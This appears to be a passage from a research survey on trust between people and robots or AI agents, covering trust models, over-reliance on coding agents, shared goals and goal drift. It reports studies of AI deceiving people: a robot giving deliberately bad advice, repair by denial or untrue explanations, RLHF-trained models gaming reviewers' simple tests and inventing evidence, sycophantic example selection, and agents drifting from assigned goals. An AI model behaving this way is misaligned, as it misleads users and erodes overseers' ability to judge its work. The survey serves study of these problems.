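Whether a robot manipulates trust can depend on a small assumption about people. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that searches 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each one. They modelled trust as a Beta distribution with mean α / (α + β), adding 10 to α after good advice and 20 to β after bad advice. A person with α = 100 and β = 50 has a mean trust of 0.67, which rises to 0.69 after one piece of good advice or falls to 0.59 after one piece of bad advice.

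When the robot assumed that distrustful people ignore its advice, it advised them honestly. When it assumed that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it gave them bad advice on purpose, which protected them in the short term but lowered their trust further. This second assumption hurt the team's score if people actually ignored the advice. With an accurate robot and low initial trust, the team then averaged −809, compared with −711 when the robot correctly assumed that people would ignore it.

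Guo and colleagues mostly corrected the manipulation by adding a bonus for advice that turned out to be right. The bonus barely affected the team's score when trust started high. When trust started low and people did the opposite of what the robot advised, the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833, because the robot gave up a strategy that worked. *ToP-ToM* (2023) later used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance between performance and trust.

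Manipulation also lowered trust in a study with real people. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver. Drivers learn not to let the car in if it is predictably polite, so the study compared this transparent version with one that was deliberately unpredictable and one that switched between the two styles. Thirty people used a driving simulator for 20 merges with each version. Their median trust, out of 7, was 5 for the transparent car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. The switching car got people to yield about as well as the unpredictable one.

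Here the driver and the car partly want different things, so the case for influence differs from the one in the table task. Influence can also help people take part. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, argue that a robot can exploit people's assumption that it acts rationally. In their study, a robot that expected people to make this assumption communicated more through its actions, and people became more involved.

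### Showing limits openly

A robot can reveal what it can't do without failing. In the shopping task from *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a person and a robot fill a bag from a list that only the person knows. The robot can't pick up small sweets, and the person can't pick up a corrosive cleaning product. Either can signal that they can't pick up an item, which the robot does by hovering over it.

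The robot jointly estimates the person's goal, the person's abilities, and what the person believes the robot can do. This prevents some false inferences. For example, a person who leaves the cleaning product on the table may want it but be unable to lift it. The robot also receives a calibration reward, which measures the overlap between the person's expectations and the robot's true chances of success and failure. If the person thinks the robot picks up an item 90% of the time and the true rate is 80%, the overlap is 0.8 for success plus 0.1 for failure, or 0.9. If the robot can never pick up the item, the overlap is only 0.1, so the robot has a reason to show the person that it can't.

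Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24, each of whom played five rounds. Over the last three rounds, teams with the robot that modelled abilities earned significantly more than teams with the one that didn't. People also reported significantly more trust in it, but the other three survey questions showed no significant difference. The two robots differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much the hovering helped.

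Open signals work only if people learn to interpret them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can adapt substantially to an AI's confidence signals through experience. Speech can also sustain trust that a robot hasn't earned. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports a study in which 227 people watched videos of a robot. A silent robot lost trust when it was faulty, but one that could speak lost almost none.

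### Repairing trust after a failure

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, modelled how a robot's words after a mistake affect people's trust. In each of 60 rounds, people could send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as an unobserved state, either high or low, that can change from round to round and affects what people do. The table gives the estimated chances that trust stays high or recovers.

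| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Failed and gave a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failed and gave a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failed, apologised and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |
| Failed and denied responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Person steered it by hand | 14% | 0% |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and a long explanation was best at restoring it. The data came from only 16 people, so small differences mean little, and the estimates of 0% and 100% are surely too extreme. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. The long explanations weren't fully honest either. One said that a staff member had cleaned the camera and the mistake wouldn't happen again, even though the robot's success rate was fixed at 75%.

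Repairing trust may even have led people to make worse choices. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. With the robot's 75% success rate, sending it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering, but people in the high-trust state sent it alone at least 91% of the time. Judged by points alone, they trusted it too much, although steering also takes effort that the points don't include.

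### Measuring trust by lost reward

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid the question of what people feel. They equate trust with reliance and define miscalibration as

reward from the best possible decisions − reward the team actually earned.

One method estimates the best decision with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which option earns the highest reward in each situation. The algorithm assumes that its choice doesn't affect the next situation. Its inputs are the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, and it recommends trusting whichever opinions match its estimate.

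In one test, researchers replayed 8,619 diagnoses by 21 endoscopists, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The endoscopists scored 5,979 with the AI's help, and the AI alone scored 6,303. The best of three bandit algorithms scored about 7,858, which was 761 points short of a perfect score, compared with 2,640 for the endoscopists with the AI's help.

Part of this gain may have little to do with trust. If the doctor and the AI are both wrong, the formula counts the loss as miscalibrated trust, even though trusting either of them wouldn't have helped. In another test, on the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release, the best bandit earned the same total in all 100 shuffled runs. A rule that rated every defendant as zero risk would do the same. The method also needs the result of each decision immediately, and Henrique and Santos haven't tried it with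 live users.

### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that a team should aim for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible. The amount needed depends on the situation, as with the thresholds of 75% for the glass and 67% for the can. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or the team can reduce the amount it needs by giving the person more control. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control back. If trust is too high, they suggest a timely warning about the robot's limits.

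For the robot that usually drops the glass, the simplest solution is to give the glass to the person, who then doesn't need to trust the robot with it. But sufficient trust is a good target only if the robot should be doing the task. If it shouldn't, a person who trusts it enough to let it proceed trusts it too much. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a simulation in which trust was highest in the scenario with the least reliable robot, where teams completed only 33.4% of their tasks. Webb and Hunt haven't yet tested their proposed framework as a whole.

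### What these models leave out

A single number can't describe trust in an agent that is good at some things and bad at others. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time with the bottles and the can, but only 10% of the time with the glass. Its average over the five objects is 81%. A person whose trust matched that average would let it take the glass, because 81% is above the 75% threshold. The trust-POMDP calculates a separate expectation for each object, but they all depend on the same θ, so a dropped bottle also changes what people expect with the can. Lee and colleagues avoid this by tracking beliefs about each ability separately.

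Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot system that estimates how much a person trusts it and how much trust it deserves, then responds when the difference exceeds a threshold. After 15 sessions, they similarly concluded that comparing the two estimates was the wrong test and that the system should work with the underlying evidence. Its estimate of deserved trust had started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task.

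Researchers also lack a good way to check their estimates of trust. Chen and colleagues fitted their model to questionnaire answers, and Mangalindan and colleagues used people's own ratings to argue that their model's hidden state represents trust. As Webb and Hunt note, people interpret such questions differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because someone may take the glass because they enjoy doing it. Webb and Hunt found that changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most, but the study had only 22 participants.

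A model fitted to one task may not work in another, because people carry some of their trust over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule. Lee and colleagues' robot assumes that people do follow it, so it may overestimate how much they learn from a single demonstration.

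Most of these tasks are also short. The table has five objects, and the delivery experiment lasted about an hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether their trust approaches the agent's real reliability. That reliability may also change over longer periods. Chen and colleagues' model assumes that the robot's abilities stay fixed, so after a software update it could give wrong estimates of both how much people should trust the robot and what they will let it do.

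## Do people rely on agents as much as the agents deserve?

The trust models in the previous section predict when a person will let an agent proceed. Usage records show what people accept, and experiments with known correct answers show whether they should have accepted it. People both accept bad output (over-reliance) and reject good output (under-reliance).

### Two scores instead of one

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a program, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Accepting a good change earns 1 point, and accepting a bad one loses 20 points. The table compares four imaginary reviewers.

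| Reviewer | Accepts overall | Accepts good changes | Rejects bad changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | −110 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 10% | −99 |
| Judges every change correctly | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 80% | 89% | 100% | 80 |

The random reviewer and the perfect one accept the same share of changes, but the random reviewer loses 99 while the perfect one earns 90. The cautious reviewer accepts the fewest changes and earns 80, almost as much as the perfect one. The right amount of caution also depends on how much a mistake loses. If a bad change lost only 1, accepting everything would also earn 80, with no time spent on checking.

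Researchers often use a single score. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that studies have measured both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. Outside experiments, researchers often have no choice but to use a single score, because nobody has checked which outputs were bad.

### What users of coding agents do

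Much of the evidence from everyday use comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

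Anthropic concludes that people gradually move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, as classified by Claude, was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), which fits this conclusion fairly well. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they seem to have had good reason to step in less.

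The same rise in automatic approval could also reflect growing complacency. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Agents produce more than people can read, repeated approval requests wear down people's attention, and their skills fade. Their position paper relies on earlier research, much of it about chatbots and older kinds of automation.

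Both readings could be true of the same person, who might notice when the agent is heading the wrong way but no longer read each command. Anthropic's data can't resolve the question without a count of the bad actions that users let through. The company mentions other explanations, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks. Those users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

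*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Anthropic's findings. It covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, and most of these developers used Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which is less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite.

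These developers clearly did not accept everything, but they may have missed less visible faults. Users kept 65% of what the agent wrote when it had written almost all the code in a session's final version, compared with 56% when they had shared the writing. An automated scanner found that the agent-written code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, and the shared code 0.15. Users therefore kept a larger share of the agent's code in the sessions where the code was less secure. The projects may have differed, though, and security matters less in a program meant for brief use.

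### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. The company suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

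The 97% figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The figure for plans isn't directly comparable, because a user may reject a good plan just to change a detail. Still, people probably think harder about a plan than about the fiftieth command of the day, because they can compare a plan with what they want.

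Anthropic also got much stronger evidence by having a research company plant an error in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

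Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was announcing a new default that removes most of these prompts. The test was also artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose mistake could delete a customer's data. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The drop during sessions may not be due to fatigue alone, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if developers did three times as well on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

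*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing human reviewers with planted errors, with a safeguard that blocks the test actions before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve proposals only as a formality, an agent that officially needs permission is in practice acting without it.

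### Trust that changes with the task

People who click through most prompts may still want to be asked about certain actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor, and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. For the other four tasks, they rated their trust between 3.80 and 3.95 and their wish for it to ask first between 2.40 and 2.85.

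One of those four tasks was to check which file to submit for a grade. The researchers designed it to have the highest stakes, but students could check the agent's answer before submitting anything. The email went to another person and couldn't be taken back, and Pochampally and colleagues suggest that these two features matter more than the stakes alone. The tasks differed in other ways too, and students rated the email task as less successful than the others, so their lower trust may partly reflect poorer results.

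Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as a risk, so poor results don't fully explain the wish for approval. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review first. An agent that asked only before actions that affect other people and can't be undone would send far fewer prompts, and people might then read them more carefully, though the study didn't test this.

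### Slow learning and unhelpful explanations

In the multi-task experiment described in the previous section, Biswas and colleagues had people decide 30 times whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. The AI was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task. People's choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. Among people who believed it was equally accurate, those more confident in their own ability let it answer less often. People who generally trusted automation had higher expectations of the AI before they saw it answer anything.

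People update their beliefs about an AI by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, which can lead to under-reliance. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. The AI then gets nine out of ten right. Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 75%, but a person who moves only half as far stops at 67.5%. If they would be right 70% of the time alone, they will keep answering when they should let the AI answer. When an AI turns out worse than expected, the same slowness leads to over-reliance.

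Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study saw the correct answer after each choice, which users of real agents often don't. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested people without such feedback. Each of 418 people in the UK saw 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, along with a reliability score for each prediction and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Their trust didn't become better calibrated as they saw more cases, which is less surprising given that they never learned which predictions were right.

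Some participants had also learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. This warning inconsistently affected how they rated single predictions, and it had no clear effect on their overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between the people in each group. The cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in single predictions matched the AI's performance, while the information they received beforehand explained only about another 3%. Participants rated the predictions but didn't act on them, so the study measured trust, not reliance.

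Explanations have a similarly weak record. Ventura and colleagues review earlier research in which explanations often increased trust without reliably improving decisions. People can mistake good presentation for evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Over-reliance fell in earlier experiments when people had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first may suit a doctor who makes a few important diagnoses, but it would be tedious for a programmer with hundreds of commands to approve.

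### How training for approval can raise trust

An agent can win more approval by doing better work or by making bad work more convincing. If p is the share of its outputs that are correct, then

approval rate = p · P(approve | correct) + (1 − p) · P(approve | wrong).

Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are correct, and people approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70%. The agent can raise this to 78% by getting 76% of its answers right, or by persuading people to approve 60% of its wrong answers. Training that rewards only approval rewards both changes equally.

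Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the question-answering reward, and approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

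In the programming experiment, reviewers usually tested a program with only two or three simple cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed more difficult ones, and its code became harder to read. In the other task, the model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models are old and the reviewers had little time, so the effect may be smaller or larger in current agents.

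An agreeable manner can also raise trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people placed more trust in the competence and morals of a sycophantic model, one that affirms what the user already believes. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their trust in a deliberately objective assistant at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the objective assistant less respectful, so its tone may explain part of the difference. Trust in the ordinary assistant didn't differ significantly from trust in two versions designed to be sycophantic.

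An assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user in this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an assistant that chooses examples to fit the user's theory instead of the truth. Suppose a rule allows any list of increasing numbers, but the user believes the numbers must be even. The assistant offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Each example follows the actual rule, but also makes the user more confident in the wrong one. A random example such as 3, 8, 11 would have exposed the mistake.

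Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless supervision can also affect training if developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work. If developers had trained an agent on the responses of Anthropic's testers, 86% of those responses would have counted in favour of the dangerous command.

### Is trust the right target?

Calibrated trust is a useful goal only if someone can tell good output from bad, and Benk and Sokol argue that in many decisions nobody can. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter, and the hiker takes it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is badly hurt. The hiker was right to believe the AI, but path length may have been the wrong thing to ask about.

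Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as a goal for "small-world" problems, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or what they want, and the AI's advice may change their goals. Relying on the AI is also just one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it, as well as recommending an option.

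The best reply comes from decision theory. In 2024, Ziyang Guo and colleagues defined good reliance by comparing people's choices with the best possible ones, given a stated set of outcomes and their values. Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that without a clearly defined decision problem, researchers can describe what people did but can't rigorously judge whether they decided well. On this view, the hiker's case shows only that the researcher chose the wrong score. A better score would include shelter and the risk of injury. Under that score, following advice based on length alone might count as over-reliance.

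Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has defined the problem. They concede that judging the decision process instead of the outcome is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

People who supervise agents face both small-world and large-world problems. Whether a command will delete a database has a definite answer, so someone who approves such a command without noticing the danger has relied on the agent too much. Rejected plans are harder to score, because a user may discover what they want only by reading a plan they don't like. In the email task, a researcher could define a good email as one the student has seen before it goes out, but the student might not have thought of that condition when telling the agent to send it.

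## How can a shared goal be represented, and do agents keep to it?

The student and the agent in the email task had the same goal, to send a good email, but they had never agreed that the student would read it first. Similarly, two cooks may both want to serve the soup and keep the stove safe, but each leaves the kitchen without checking that the other is watching the stove, believing that they are.

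### Having the same goal and sharing one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain in a park, everyone runs to the same shelter, each acting for themselves. Dancers performing in the park could make the same movements, but they would be acting together. A reward function that scored only where people ended up would give both groups the same score.

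Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a convoy of two cars to work out what a shared goal requires. The first driver leads until the second knows the way home. If each intends only to do their part as long as the other does, nothing stops the leader from speeding away when he realises that he doesn't know where the other driver lives. The convoy can break up even without this, because if the second driver pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may think that driver now knows the way.

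Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal. Two partners have one if they mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal yet and that both want to reach it. Mutual belief is like common ground, except that the belief may be false. They must also mutually believe that each of them is in one of three situations:

- They are still pursuing the goal.
- They believe the goal has been reached, and they aim to make this mutually believed.
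- They believe the goal is impossible, and they aim to make this mutually believed.

This commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies.

The duty to tell a partner follows from this definition. A robot that discovers that the stove is broken can stop trying to make soup, but it must make sure the cook knows. The cook can keep chopping without constantly checking on the robot, because it would tell her if she were wasting her time. The theory also explains why people working together say "ready" and "uh-huh" so often, since these signals maintain the mutual belief.

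The definition makes some convenient assumptions, including that the partners can always reach each other. It also makes shared goals fragile, because the partners have no joint commitment if one suspects that the other isn't committed, even if the other thinks they have one.

### Plans that fit together

People who share a goal can still get in each other's way. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner together. She will make the appetizer, he will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Neither needs to know every step of the other's cooking, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time. They both need to know how they will make the dessert.

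In Grosz and Kraus's model, partners share a plan if they mutually believe in a recipe (a way to do the task), intend the whole task to succeed, intend each other's parts to succeed, and have plans for the parts. The plan can be incomplete. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe. Grosz and Kraus offer the model as a specification for designing agents, not as a program to run directly.

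The philosopher Michael Bratman requires similar things of what he calls shared cooperative activity. In Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, its three features are responsiveness to each other, commitment to the activity, and commitment to supporting each other. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions that together are enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston:

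1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to mesh, meaning that both can succeed, and intends that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
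5. All this is largely out in the open.

The two travellers can have different reasons for going, so an agent and a person could share a goal in this sense without having the same values.

Philosophers disagree about whether sharing a goal creates obligations. Margaret Gilbert argues that if Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack hurries ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him because he owes her his part. Bratman replies that a string quartet can play together because the players' intentions and plans fit, even if they all deny owing each other anything. A designer can use Levesque and colleagues' rule without settling this, because testing whether an agent reports that a goal is impossible doesn't require deciding whether it has a moral duty to do so.

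### One instruction in several formats

Someone has to write a goal down before an agent can keep to it. The table shows several ways to write "serve the soup, but never leave the stove unattended".

| Format | The kitchen task | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 20 for serving, minus a penalty for each step the lit stove is unattended | Trade-offs and degrees of failure | The force of "never" |
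| Probability distribution over reward functions | 50% "stand beside it", 50% "look in now and then" | Doubt about what the person meant | Meanings nobody listed |
| Temporal logic | ◇ served ∧ □ (lit → attended) | A strict rule for the whole task | Degrees of failure and speed |
| Reward machine | 1 for serving if there has been no lapse, otherwise 0 | Stages and relevant history | Anything its events don't record |
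| Plain language | The sentence itself | Context and unstated exceptions | A definite test of success |

With a reward function, the designer has to choose a penalty for breaking the rule. If the cook is out of the room and the robot would have to leave the stove for five steps to serve the soup, a penalty of 1 per step means it still gains 20 − 5 = 15 by leaving. A penalty above 4 would stop it, but in a smaller kitchen where serving takes two steps, the penalty would have to be above 10. If the penalty is very large, such as 1,000, a 3% chance that the stove will be unattended for one step gives an expected loss of 30, and the robot does better by never lighting the stove.

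A probability distribution over reward functions, like the belief over hidden goals in an assistance game, can represent the robot's uncertainty about what "unattended" means. Suppose leaving for five steps carries a penalty of 30 if someone has to stand beside the stove, and no penalty if looking in now and then is enough. If both readings are equally likely, leaving gives an average reward of 20 − 15 = 5, and staying gives 0. If the robot can ask first, it leaves only when that is allowed, which raises the average to 10. If it has no way to learn more, it acts as if it had a single reward function with a penalty of 15.

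Temporal logic describes what has to be true over time. In the table, ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always", so the formula requires that someone serves the soup at some point and that someone is attending the stove whenever it is lit. Serving more soup can't make up for leaving the lit stove unattended. But even a one-second lapse makes the formula permanently false, so the robot then gains nothing by going back to the stove. The formula also treats soup served at midnight the same as soup served at seven.

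A reward machine is a small chart of stages that determines which reward the agent can earn next. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use one for a robot that has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The soup version could look like this:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Soup ready, stove attended | Ready to serve | 0 |
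| Ready to serve | Soup served, stove attended | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Lit stove unattended | Failed | 0 |

An ordinary reward function depends only on the latest step, so it can't adjust the reward for serving after an earlier lapse unless the state records that lapse. A reward machine's current stage provides this memory. A designer could add a "lapse" stage with a smaller reward for returning to the stove and then serving, which would give the robot a reason to repair its mistake. However, a reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it can't count an unlimited number of lapses.

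Sources disagree about whether reward machines or temporal logic can express more. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive because they can't state conditions on infinite sequences of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formats and proves that each of the two can express tasks that the other can't. The sources seem to disagree because they compare different things. Subramani and colleagues look at how a format ranks policies, and a formula that can only be true or false can't rank five soups above four and four above three.

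### From a sentence to a rule

Plain language is the easiest format for the person, and it lets the robot use common sense. If a robot is told to keep the stove attended, most people would still expect it to leave if a child fell in the next room. But it's unclear from the instruction whether the robot itself counts as someone attending the stove, or whether a lit stove still needs watching after dinner.

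Some systems translate a goal stated in ordinary language into a formal rule. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break the translation into questions with fixed answers, so that a robot with little computing power can do it. A formal rule makes it possible to guarantee that the robot follows it correctly, but the rule may not match what the person meant.

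The robot also has to recognise when the conditions in the rule hold. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine, and a model that interprets images judges which conditions hold. Because the image model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each stage instead of treating one as certain.

Suppose the stove is really unattended in 1% of images. The image model reports 90% of these lapses, but also reports a lapse in 5% of the images where someone is there. A machine that believed every report would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 safe images. By Bayes' rule, a single report means a real lapse with a probability of only

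0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

The robot's estimated probability that nothing had gone wrong would therefore still be 85%. In tests on grid-world navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in 3D, Parac and Ardon's system succeeded more often than earlier methods that used image models to supply rewards.

### What a common reward leaves out

None of these formats, as written in the table, includes the duties of a joint commitment, such as telling a partner that the goal has become impossible. Suppose the robot and the cook both receive 20 points when either of them serves the soup, and the robot finds out that the stove is broken. The expected reward is now 0 whatever the cook does, so the robot gains nothing by telling her, and she could spend an hour chopping vegetables for a soup that neither can make. If they could make a salad for 10 points instead, the robot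 would have a reason to tell her, but only to earn those points.

A common reward doesn't require mutual belief or meshing plans either. Training may produce both when they raise the score, as in the cooking games described earlier. A complete reward function would also count the cook's wasted hour, which would give the robot a reason to tell her, but the designer would have to think of every such loss in advance.

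The duty could also be part of the goal itself. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a self-driving car a temporal-logic goal that includes the driver's trust. The car has to visit three intersections in order without letting trust fall below 2 out of 7. When it arrives, the probability that trust is at least 6 must be at least 50%. They tested the approach with 21 people in a driving simulator.

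A kitchen robot's goal could similarly require that whenever the robot learns the soup can't be made, the cook soon knows too. The robot would then have to estimate what she knows, which is about as hard as estimating her trust. Such goals also need to be specified carefully, because a car can meet a target for trust either by driving well or by misleading the driver.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

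A carefully written goal is useful only if the agent keeps pursuing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do so by having them manage a fictional company's investments. The system message told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received news and prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. One group of stocks suited the assigned goal and another suited the competing one.

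Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues measured drift through action as

share of budget invested in the right stocks without interference − share invested in them during the test.

If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% in the test, its score was 0.2. If it put a larger share into them in the test than when left alone, its score was 0. A second score measured drift through inaction, when the agent failed to sell stocks that no longer suited its goal.

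In the first test, the agent spent 30 quarters receiving messages that favoured the competing goal without directly telling it to change its own, such as complaints from investors and news of successful rivals. When the system message only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. The most persuasive messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by saying that higher profits would help pension funds.

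In the second test, the agent first pursued profits for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step towards its real goal of reducing emissions. It then had to notice when it had met a condition, such as managing more than $5 billion, and return to the real goal. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, with or without the hostile messages, and kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). However, it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks.

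The models generally drifted from the goal more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. For example, an agent could buy the right stocks each quarter but still hold a portfolio full of the wrong ones because it didn't sell them.

### Why agents drift

One possible cause of drift is that the original instruction is too far back in the text. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance alone doesn't explain it.

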